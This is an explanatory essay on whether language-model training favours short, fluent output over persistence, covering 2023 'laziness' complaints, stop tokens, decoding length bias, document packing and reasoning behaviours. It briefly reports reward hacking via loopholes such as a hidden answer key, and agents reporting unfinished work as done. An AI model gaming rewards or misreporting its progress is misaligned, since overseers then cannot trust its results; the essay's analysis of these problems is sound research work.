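# Whether training rewards brevity and fluency over sustained effort in language models

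## The claim, and how a language model decides when to stop

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well on some measure, rather than by writing rules for what it should produce. Users complain both that the models write too much and that they stop before the work is done. Both complaints can apply to the same model. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers from Claude's maker, Anthropic, has one troubleshooting entry for long, dense prose and another for a turn that ends with the work unfinished.

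People explain this differently. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, quotes the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who attributes it to companies training models to solve problems without much compute (processing power) "for obvious economic reasons". Bryan Cantrill (2026), a software engineer at the computer company Oxide, makes what sounds like the reverse complaint in *The peril of laziness lost*, that models aren't lazy enough. "Work costs nothing to an LLM", he writes, so nothing stops it from piling up more code.

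Cantrill means laziness as a compliment. He takes it from Larry Wall's book on the programming language Perl, which lists it among a programmer's virtues. The lazy programmer thinks hard now about a simple design so that nobody has to do tedious work later. Cantrill argues that a model has no future work to save itself, and that left alone it makes systems larger without making them better. His example is a website that the investor Garry Tan built with such tools while boasting of 37,000 lines of code a day. All of DTrace, the diagnostic tool for operating systems that Cantrill helped create, comes to about 60,000 lines. Another engineer examined the site and found that loading it once also loaded a stray text editor and eight variants of the same logo, one of them an empty file.

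Bengio and Cantrill disagree less than their words suggest. Bengio describes models that do too little work, and in effect Cantrill does too, since the eight logos remained because nobody had done the work of choosing one. They do disagree about length. Neither has much evidence. Bengio asserted to a reporter what companies want, and Cantrill has one website, whose human owner was proud of the line count.

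### The claim at its strongest, and its parts

*How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and lazy* (titotal, 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fuller argument. Titotal, a computational physicist who disclaims expertise in machine learning, imagines a researcher breeding mice to solve mazes. The researcher can't see into the maze and only times how long the cheese lasts. A mouse that squeezes through a weak spot in a wall reaches the cheese in seconds, faster than a mouse that learned the route, so the researcher breeds from the mouse that cheated. If the researcher blocks that hole, the mice find another.

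On this account, companies are in the researcher's position. Suppose a company has two models that look equally impressive at coding, but one costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to respond. The company will probably drop the expensive one. If that model's work was careful and the cheaper model's work only looked careful, the company has selected for corner-cutting, even if nobody there wanted to.

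The strongest form of the claim, with Bengio's remark included, is that training and commercial selection push models toward the cheapest output that passes for good. Every piece of text a model generates costs its maker money, and whoever judges the output (a paid grader, a customer, an automatic test) sees the result but rarely the work behind it. On this view, polish costs less to produce than work, so the models that survive selection write smoothly, keep it short and quit early.

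The argument's weak point is the word "cheapest". Selection of this kind favours whatever makes a given impression with the least effort, and if judges mistake length for thoroughness, that may be padding. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, described roughly this pattern to Nolan. Human graders favoured longer answers, so models learned to keep going. Long answers then cost too much, so developers pushed for concision, and a developer who pushes too hard gets a model that quietly does less than the user asked. Another problem is that titotal's two-model example concerns a choice between finished products, so it doesn't show which part of training, if any, produced the model that cuts corners.

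It is better, then, to take the claim as three claims:

1. Training favours short outputs, shorter than the task warrants.
2. Training favours fluent outputs, ones that read as natural and well formed whether or not they are correct or complete.
3. Training fails to reward persistence, which here means continuing to do useful work until the task is done or further work has stopped paying.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Singhal's padded answers would support the claim about fluency and count against the claim about brevity. A model that learned to give correct answers in as few words as possible would do the opposite. The claim about persistence needs a different kind of evidence because it is about something the model lacks. A model can lack persistence just because its score never depended on continued work, even if training never punished that work.

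### How an output ends

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the user's request and its own output so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. One token in the vocabulary is the end-of-text token, and the software stops when it picks this token. No separate component sets a word count beforehand or checks whether the job is finished.

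A little arithmetic shows how sensitive this is. Write *h*ₜ for the probability of the end-of-text token at step *t*, supposing the output has got that far. The probability that the output ends exactly at step *n* is then

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ₋₁) × *h*ₙ.

If *h* were the same at every step, the average output would be 1/*h* tokens long, which is 100 tokens at 1% and 200 at 0.5%. In practice, *h* varies widely, staying near zero in the middle of a sentence and jumping after a sentence that sounds like a conclusion. Still, a change of half a percentage point at each step can double the length of an answer, and training can easily shift a probability by that much without anyone intending to change the length.

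OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, describes two stop tokens. One marks a finished answer, and the other marks a request to use a tool, such as a weather lookup. The software stops generating after either one. The documentation also specifies that example texts for training should end with the token for a finished answer, so the examples also teach the model where to stop.

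Some outputs end for reasons other than the model's own stop token. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says a Claude response can also end because it reached a cap set by the developer, filled the context window (the most text the model can handle at once), or triggered a safety classifier. Researchers who count short answers without checking why each one ended will wrongly attribute some of them to training. The same page says Claude sometimes returns an empty response right after receiving a tool's result. One cause is that the developer has been adding text after every tool result. The conversation then shows a user speaking at each of those points, and Claude continues the pattern by ending its turn, even though the task is unfinished.

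### What each stage of training optimises

Developers usually train a model in four stages.

- Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss on a huge body of existing text, −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁), which is the sum over tokens of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.
- Fine-tuning on examples minimises the same loss on a much smaller set of model answers to requests, so that the model imitates them.
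- Preference training raises the score that outputs get from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons which of two outputs people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers raises the probability of rollouts (complete outputs sampled from the model) that earn a verifiable reward, which is to say that they pass an automatic check such as a known answer or a test suite.

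IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* attributes many of the recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It adds that the method can teach reward hacking, where a model gets the score through a loophole such as a hidden answer key. Bengio described reward hacking to Nolan as a sort of laziness, a path of least resistance.

All four stages can change the probability of the end-of-text token. In pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learns to predict it where each text ends. In preference training and reinforcement learning, the score typically applies to the whole output, and training makes the tokens of a high-scoring output more likely, including the end-of-text token. Training therefore makes stopping too soon more likely if such outputs still score well, and less likely if they reliably score poorly.

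### Three lengths, and effort

"Length" can refer to the visible answer, the reasoning tokens a model writes to work through a problem before answering, or an agent's trajectory. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and its trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and the results it observes. Arguments about lazy models often switch between these three meanings.

The gpt-oss models keep reasoning and answer in separate channels, and OpenAI tells developers not to show users the reasoning. In its worked example, a user asks for 2 + 2. The model writes in its reasoning that this is simple arithmetic and that it should provide the answer, then answers. In the encoded version, the reasoning takes 18 tokens and the answer 8, so the user sees less than half of the text even for a question this simple. Reasoning can also leave too little room for the answer. According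 to ITHome's *Opus 5.5 干一半就开溜？*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's guidance, one cap covers reasoning and answer together on Claude Opus 5.5, and an old cap can now cut an answer off halfway because the reasoning has used up the allowance.

Anthropic found that each prompt to Claude Code, its coding agent, led to a trajectory of about 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, keeps the run going. In the simple loop shown in Anthropic's documentation, the harness runs the model, and if the response includes a tool call, it runs the tool, returns the result and runs the model again. The run ends at the first response without a tool call, whatever else that response contains, so a short run may mean the task was finished or abandoned. When Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, it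 counted a completed task, a question to the user and an interruption by the user all as stops.

If effort means reasoning or actions that raise the chance of completing the task, none of these lengths is effort. Suppose someone asks whether 2,021 is a prime number. One 300-word answer defines primes, mentions their use in cryptography, observes that 2,021 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and concludes that it appears to be prime. Another answer is just "No, it is 43 × 47."

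The long answer did three divisions and got the wrong result. To find the short answer by trial, a model has to try the fourteen primes up to the square root of 2,021, which is just under 45. The first thirteen fail, and the last, 43, divides it. A model that gave up after 41 would have done nearly all the work and still been wrong, but any division after 43 would be unnecessary, so persistence here means stopping at 43. The short answer doesn't prove effort either, since a model that had memorised the factorisation could give it without doing any divisions. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the reasoning or test the model on a different number.

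### The complaints of 2023

People began calling language models "lazy" in the last weeks of 2023, when the complaints were about GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Digital Trends quotes a user who complained on 28 November that a request for a table now produced only its first three lines. Sherry, in *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness*, describes another user who asked for a spreadsheet of 15 entries with eight columns each. ChatGPT filled in one entry and offered it as a template for the user to complete.

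OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, the company said that the model had not changed itself, but that differences in behaviour can be subtle and a fault that affects only some prompts may take a long time to notice. In further posts, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, it said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and in how often they refuse. These statements don't rule out training as the cause, because the complaints that Sherry collected began in November and the 11 November update could itself have introduced the fault.

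Some users suspected OpenAI of making the model write fewer tokens to save computing power, the same explanation Bengio gave more than two years later. Others proposed that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. Rob Lynch, a software product manager, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt with a date in either May or December and counting the characters in its answers. The December answers were shorter on average, and the developer Theia Vogel reported the same pattern. Jeffrey called the result inconclusive in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*. Even if the difference was real, character counts measure only the length of the visible answer, so the December answers may have completed just as much of the task.

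Users also made the opposite complaint in the same period. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, cites a Reddit user who asked for at most three or four sentences and got a paragraph of ten.

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (25 January 2024) announced a revised GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "laziness", which the company described as cases where the model doesn't complete a task. This describes a lack of persistence, whether or not the answers also got shorter. On 4 February Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. Neither announcement gave a cause. People have since used the word for agents that report unfinished work as done, and for Claude Code, whose users made much the same accusation in the spring of 2026.

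## Whether next-token prediction favours short or fluent text

Pretraining comes first, so a bias toward brevity there could carry over into every later stage. The loss is a sum over tokens, so a text of 2,000 tokens has a higher loss than one of 200. At first glance, this suggests that a model could lower its loss by writing less.

Next-token prediction can't favour short or fluent text, because during pretraining the model predicts text that developers supply rather than writing its own. At each position, it receives the true tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a setup researchers call teacher forcing. The model can change its probabilities but not the length of the text, and giving the end-of-text token too high or too low a probability raises the loss.

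### What the loss does to length

Take a crude model that uses the same stopping probability *h* at every step, and train it on *N* texts with *T* tokens in all, counting the end-of-text tokens. The texts end at *N* positions and continue at the other *T* − *N*, so the part of the loss that depends on *h* is

−*N* log *h* − (*T* − *N*) log(1 − *h*).

The loss is lowest at *h* = *N*/*T*, which is one divided by the average length of the texts. A model with a constant *h* writes 1/*h* tokens on average, so its outputs have the same average length as the training texts. Raising *h* further would reduce the loss at the endings, but would increase it by a larger total at the places where the text continued.

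A real model can vary *h* with what it has read so far, and for such a model there is a stronger result. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the loss on a text *x* is −log *q*(*x*), where *q* is the model's distribution over complete texts. If *P* is the distribution that the training texts come from, the average loss is

E[−log *q*(*x*)] = H(*P*) + KL(*P* ‖ *q*).

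The first term, the entropy of the texts, doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *P*, and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model produces every text exactly as often as it occurs in the training distribution, which means it also reproduces the distribution of lengths. If half the texts with a certain opening stop within 10 tokens and the other half run to 1,000, that model's continuations of the opening will do the same.

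Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences, so writing one token at a time does not prevent a model from producing long text that takes sustained effort.

Next-token prediction therefore doesn't reward brevity. It doesn't reward persistence either, because a model never attempts a task during pretraining and so can't gain by continuing or giving up. But this applies to the ideal model, and the errors of actual models could still favour short outputs. Machine translation researchers thought for some years that those errors did.

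### The most probable output is a poor guide to the typical one

Suppose a model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 1% at every step, including the first. Its outputs average 100 tokens and only one in a hundred is empty, but the empty output is still more probable than any other single output.

To see why, suppose also that whenever the model continues, one particular word has a 50% chance, which is a high probability for a single word. The empty output has a probability of 0.01. The most probable one-word output has a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.005, and each further word roughly halves this. At 99 words it is about 6 × 10⁻³³. The non-empty outputs together have 99% of the probability, but it is spread over so many of them that each has less than 0.5%.

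The length of the output therefore depends on how the software uses the probabilities. In this example, sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, produces 100 tokens on average. Searching for the most probable complete text produces an empty text. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, never stops, because at every step a word has a probability of about 50% and the end-of-text token only 1%.

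### The evidence from machine translation

Translation systems of the 2010s searched for a translation by keeping a fixed number of the best-scoring partial translations, known as the beam, at each step. They then returned the best-scoring complete translation. A wider beam finds more probable translations, which one would expect to be better.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that wider beams made translations shorter and worse. When they widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 for Russian-to-English translation, the output shrank from 90% to 31% of the length of the human reference translations, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 24.9 to 3.7.

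Murray and Chiang attribute the short translations to how candidates are scored. A translation's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it can only fall as the translation grows. In their example, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation scored −10.1, and the correct translation's score was below that by the third step. A narrow beam happens to avoid the problem because the empty translation starts in 622nd place among the candidates, so the beam discards it before the correct translation falls behind it. When Murray and Chiang added a fixed reward per word to the score, the beam of 1,000 again produced translations of about the right length, and BLEU recovered to 25.7.

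Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. Every added token lowers a translation's score, so the search could abandon any partial translation that scored below the best complete one found so far. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

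| Decoding method | Output length relative to reference | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.02 | 29.3 | 73.6% |
| Beam of 10 | 1.00 | 30.3 | 57.7% |
| Exact search | 0.06 | 2.1 | 0% |

Ordinary translation systems worked only because their search often missed the model's most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model itself is biased toward short translations. Forbidding very short outputs didn't fix the problem, since many translations were then less than half the length of the source sentence.

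Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, accepted these results but rejected that conclusion. They argue that a short most-probable output is weak evidence of how long the model's outputs are on average. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew random samples from them. The lengths of the samples matched those of the human translations reasonably well, while beam search usually produced translations that were too short. In 1,000 samples per sentence, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared 1.2 times on average. Despite their more accurate lengths, the samples were worse translations than the beam search output, in one case by a wide margin.

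Empty outputs don't necessarily mean that a model is badly trained. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a few training examples that contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad text is far more probable than any single good abstract, and a perfect model would assign the same probabilities. Sampling from that model would still produce a bad text only about once in a trillion tries.

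They also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of their 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on example answers, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

The effect therefore exists in language models as well as translation systems, but it doesn't arise when a chatbot samples its answers, because sampling doesn't search for the most probable text. Developers often adjust the sampling, for example to favour likely tokens or exclude unlikely ones. These adjustments can shorten or lengthen an answer, since they make the end-of-text token more likely where it was already likely and less likely or impossible where it was unlikely. The translation results are so a poor explanation for short answers from a current model.

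### Outputs longer than the training examples

There is better evidence that next-token training can make a model stop early, though only when the model has to produce sequences longer than those it was trained on. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, tested small networks under this condition. One task was to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into a series of actions for a robot. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on action sequences shorter than 36 tokens. It got none of the longer sequences right when it chose where to stop, but got all of them right when the experimenters blocked the end-of-text token and ended each output at the correct length.

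Here the model failed only because it stopped too early, since it could produce the rest of the answer. With a cutoff of 22 tokens, however, blocking the end-of-text token raised the transformer's accuracy from zero to only 53%, so it was also getting some of the content wrong.

Learning where to stop can make a model's output less accurate, even when the model doesn't choose the stopping point. On the 22-token version, an older type of network called an LSTM got 18% right after training with end-of-text tokens and 61% after training without them. The experimenters chose the stopping point in both cases. In a second task, closing brackets in sequences ten times longer than those in training, accuracy was 60–68% with the token and 86–98% without it. Newman and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the end track their position in the sequence, and that this tracking fails beyond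 the lengths used in training. In a third experiment, on German-to-English translation, leaving out the token made no consistent difference.

The networks stopped early because every training example was short, so their behaviour can be explained without a preference for short text. Large models have trained on very long documents, so the concern for them is limited to requests for much longer versions of tasks whose examples happen to be short. Long examples can cause the opposite problem. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites work on models that had trained on long captions and kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture.

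An experiment on reasoning is also evidence against the idea that next-token prediction favours short text. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models from scratch to find the route through a network with the lowest total weight, using worked solutions that were all correct but differed in efficiency. The models predicted the next token more confidently after training on the inefficient solutions than after training on the efficient ones. A longer solution can be easier to predict if each step follows plainly from the last.

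### How little a decisive token weighs

The claim about fluency is better supported. The loss gives every word equal weight, but in a written solution to a maths problem, most of the words are ordinary phrasing and only a few belong to the steps that decide whether the answer is right.

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. Suppose a model's loss on a 1,000-token solution is 1 nat per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the token that came next. The total is 1,000 nats. Now suppose one token is decisive, say a minus sign, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 where a better model would give 0.9. The difference in loss is

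log(0.9 / 0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.2 nats,

or about 0.2% of the total. The model could make up for it by raising the typical probability of the other 999 tokens from 36.8% to 36.9%. Two models can thus have almost the same loss on this text although one of them would write the wrong sign nine times as often as the other.

Training does push the model to get the minus sign right. At each position, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a token at 0.1 gets nine times the push of a token at 0.9. The ideal model from the earlier derivation gets both the sign and the wording right, so the two compete only in a model that can't yet manage both. Such a model will probably learn the wording first, because the same phrases recur across millions of texts, while the right sign depends on the problem at hand.

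Even the ideal model is only as correct as its texts. Where an author wrote a plus by mistake, the loss rewards the plus.

### Probable answers in place of correct ones

If models learn wording first, one would expect a natural-sounding answer sometimes to displace a correct but odd one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression*, published in 2024, tested this. They start from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

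P(input | output) × P(output).

When a model decodes a message in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, only one message fits the coded text, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But the model's estimate of that factor is imprecise, so several messages remain plausible, and the second factor, how probable each message is as English, helps determine which one the model chooses.

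The results fit the claim about fluency. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. On a task that required it to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the figures were 83% and 2%. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that some names "were changed" for security reasons, when the correct decoding was "were chanted". The wrong word reads better but is exactly as long as the right one, so the experiment doesn't support the claim about brevity.

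McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models can't produce them. They chose tasks on which models make mistakes and used plain prompts. They also concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show the effect, whether or not it works by predicting the next token. The models they tested had also gone through later training, but they don't analyse the effects of that training.

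Later training reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. When o1 had to form acronyms from the second letters of words, an unfamiliar version of the usual first-letter task, its accuracy hardly changed (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens. At least on this task, o1 did not behave like a model with a built-in tendency to stop early, which would have used few extra tokens and lost accuracy.

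### A decision that training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can leave a model unable to predict a crucial token. They distinguish this deeper problem from the familiar one of compounding errors. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token output has a more than 86% chance of containing a mistake. That argument assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well and only makes occasional errors while generating text, which software could correct by checking the output and backtracking.

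The demonstration uses a graph puzzle. Several separate paths lead out from a central starting point, and one of them ends at a given goal. The model receives a list of all the connections and has to write out the path from start to goal. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because only one path leads back from the goal.

During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each point. It can predict the fourth node by looking up which connection leaves the third, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The cheat works everywhere except at the first step out of the centre, where the model has to choose a path. Predicting the later nodes could have taught the model to trace the route back from the goal, but once it has learned the cheat, it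 only practises looking up connections. Both kinds of network that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested failed on new graphs of the same type.

A model in this state picks a path more or less at random and then follows it correctly, so it writes a well-formed path to the wrong place. This fits the claim that training favours fluency, but the small weight of decisive tokens can't explain it. With five paths, a blind guess at the first step gives a loss of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, and the remaining steps add almost nothing. The decisive token therefore accounts for nearly all the remaining loss, yet training still doesn't fix the error. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation, because a transformer can learn the solution under a slightly different objective but fails under the next-token objective even with plenty of data.

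Researchers have since tried several such objectives. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success with training a model to predict several future tokens at once without seeing the ones before them. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that this kind of training helps because next-token prediction entangles the learning signals from different layers, which makes the pattern hard to find. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five, and only a model that had also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results from training a model to predict its own next internal state. It also finds that the multi-token methods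 it compared made ordinary next-token prediction worse, which gives developers a reason to hesitate before adopting them.

The puzzle's relevance to large language models is less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model that had already learned from ordinary text, and it failed too, so the problem isn't limited to networks trained only on graphs. But the puzzle is artificial. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, cites contrasting work in which models trained only to predict the next token represent whole phrases and concepts internally, and interprets this as a sign that they plan ahead. A model that can write reasoning tokens can also avoid the difficulty by listing the path backwards from the goal before it answers, which makes every step, including the first, a simple lookup. Whether it does this depends on the texts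 it has learned to imitate and on what later training rewards.

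## How training texts set the length and persistence that models imitate

Next-token prediction makes a model copy the lengths of its training texts, so pretraining can still favour short outputs if those texts are short, as most are. *Programming Every Example* (2024) reports an average document length of 1,217 tokens in RedPajama-V2, a large open collection of web text, with a significant share of documents under 100 tokens. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset drawn from German academic websites, the median web page has 337 tokens and the median PDF has 1,292.

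Long documents account for a much larger share of text than of documents. A quarter of the tokens in RefinedGAW are in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) measured 7.9 million PDFs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. Files of three pages or fewer made up 46% of the collection but held 6% of its text, while files of more than 50 pages made up 5% and held 54%.

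The number of documents and the number of tokens both affect how a model learns when to stop, because each document has only one ending, however long it is. In Foppiano's collection, 3% of the documents that contained any text held half the tokens. A model trained on this collection would get half its examples of continuing from those documents, but only 3% of its examples of stopping.

Length also depends on the kind of text. *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte open corpus, consists mostly of short documents with a long tail of very long ones. *LADM* (2025) counts its documents of 32,000 tokens or more by source, including these:

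| Source within the Pile | Long documents | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 216,616 | 49,207 |
| Web pages | 60,066 | 56,367 |
| Code from GitHub | 54,844 | 44,336 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 34,037 | 80,471 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 4,607 | 84,491 |
| Wikipedia | 4,348 | 52,711 |

Training documents vary widely in length. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found a 28-million-token encyclopedia in the Pile, and documents containing only blank space in four of the ten corpora it examined. A model trained on such a mixture learns different lengths for different kinds of text rather than one preferred length.

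One step in collecting the text does remove long documents. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. That limit truncated 23% of the PDFs in Foppiano's collection, and those PDFs held 63% of the text. A truncated PDF is usually unreadable. Of two common extraction programs, one recovered 11.4% of the text in the truncated files and the other 1.4%, so a developer who relied on the stored copies would have lost more than half the text in the collection. The limit is now five times higher, but Foppiano estimates that files holding 30% of the text would still exceed it.

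This bias toward short documents is real but limited. The old limit truncated only about 2% of ordinary web pages, and FinePDFs, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, recovered just over half of its truncated PDFs by downloading them again.

### Cutting documents to fit a window

Models train on windows of a fixed number of tokens, and documents rarely fit them exactly. Developers usually join all the documents into one stream, often with an end-of-text token after each, and cut the stream at regular intervals (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*).

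Ding and colleagues give an example with an eight-token window and documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Slicing the joined text after tokens 8, 16 and 24 cuts three of the five documents, although only the first is too long for a window. Their method, Best-fit Packing, cuts only the documents that are too long and then fits the pieces together. Here the pieces have 8, 6, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, and they fit into four windows (8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3), the same number that slicing needs. On real corpora, the method needed at most 0.01% more windows than slicing.

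Slicing a training document in two makes the model predict the second half, including the ending, without having seen the first. It doesn't teach the model to stop at the cut, because there is no end-of-text token there. The overall rate of endings also stays the same, since every document keeps its ending.

Ding and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how training on incomplete texts worsens prediction. Suppose a text begins with a 0 or a 1, each equally likely, and every later token repeats that first token with some fixed probability above one half. A model trained on whole texts can use the first token to predict every later one. A model trained on windows that lack the first token has to infer it from the later ones, so its predictions are worse at every later position even with unlimited data, although the gap shrinks as the text goes on.

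They then trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training documents were sliced or packed. The models for ordinary text had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and those for code had 7 billion. Packing reduced the share of programs that used an undefined name from 5.1% to 2.4% on one set of programming problems and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another. It also raised average reading comprehension scores by about two percentage points.

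Slicing documents made these models write overly long news summaries, which counts against the claim that training favours brevity. When the prompt asked for a three-sentence summary of a news article, the model trained on sliced documents wrote 4.89 sentences on average and the model trained on packed documents wrote 3.13. With windows four times as long, which cut fewer documents, the averages were 3.72 and 3.23. On a second dataset, both methods produced summaries of about one sentence. Ding and colleagues argue that a model trained on fragments learns to rely less on earlier text, which here includes the instruction about length.

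Developers have since changed their practice, but not uniformly. *NSP* (2026) calls packing the standard choice for long-context training, using a form that also stops the model from using one document to predict another in the same window. But *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), which trains a small model on Romanian fables, still joins the stories into one stream and cuts it every 2,048 tokens, which it describes as in line with prevailing practice. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) warns that NeMo, a widely used training framework, can split documents at random unless the developer packs them beforehand.

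### Texts that leave out the work

Even intact documents omit much of the work behind them, because people mostly publish results. A web page that gives the factors of 2,021 as 43 and 47 is unlikely to list the thirteen primes its author tried first, and a mathematical paper leaves out the three weeks its author spent on a proof that failed.

An ideal next-token predictor reproduces what authors wrote but not the work they did beforehand. An author can put the answer in the first sentence because they have already found it. A model that imitates the text also puts the answer first, but without having searched for it. Training on such texts doesn't penalize persistence, but a model can't learn from them what it looks like to notice that an approach has failed and try another.

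The argument doesn't apply to all text. Ubuntu's chat logs contain long conversations in which people try to fix their computers, and textbooks and forums often contain step-by-step solutions. How much of the work is missing from training texts is therefore an empirical question. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had a language model search a random sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text, and count the places where an author checked a result or abandoned a failing approach. Both were infrequent, even though developers had assembled these collections to teach mathematical reasoning.

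### An experiment that put the work back

Gandhi and colleagues asked why the same training improved one model much more than another of similar size. They used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer around step 30 of 250, when its accuracy also began to climb.

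They traced the difference to four behaviours:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that has failed and trying another;
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-70B, more than twenty times larger, still seldom backtracked, so size alone didn't make up for the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes appears in a successful rollout, so a model that never backtracks can't receive a reward for it.

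To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown problems using only prescribed behaviours, then fine-tuned both models on sets of 1,000 solutions before reinforcement learning. One of the five sets used all four behaviours, and the others used backtracking alone or with one other behaviour. Both models improved substantially after training on sets that included backtracking, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.

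Two control sets tested whether the extra tokens alone could explain the gain. One left the space for reasoning empty, and the other filled it with as many meaningless placeholder tokens as there were reasoning tokens in the set with all four behaviours. Llama scored 30–35% after training on either, no better than before. The empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using behaviours it already had. The placeholder result is good evidence for separating length from effort.

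Llama did just as well after training on solutions that were all wrong as it did after training on correct ones, as long as the solutions contained the right behaviours. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviours that helped and weakened the rest. Models first trained on all four behaviours verified and backtracked more, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less.

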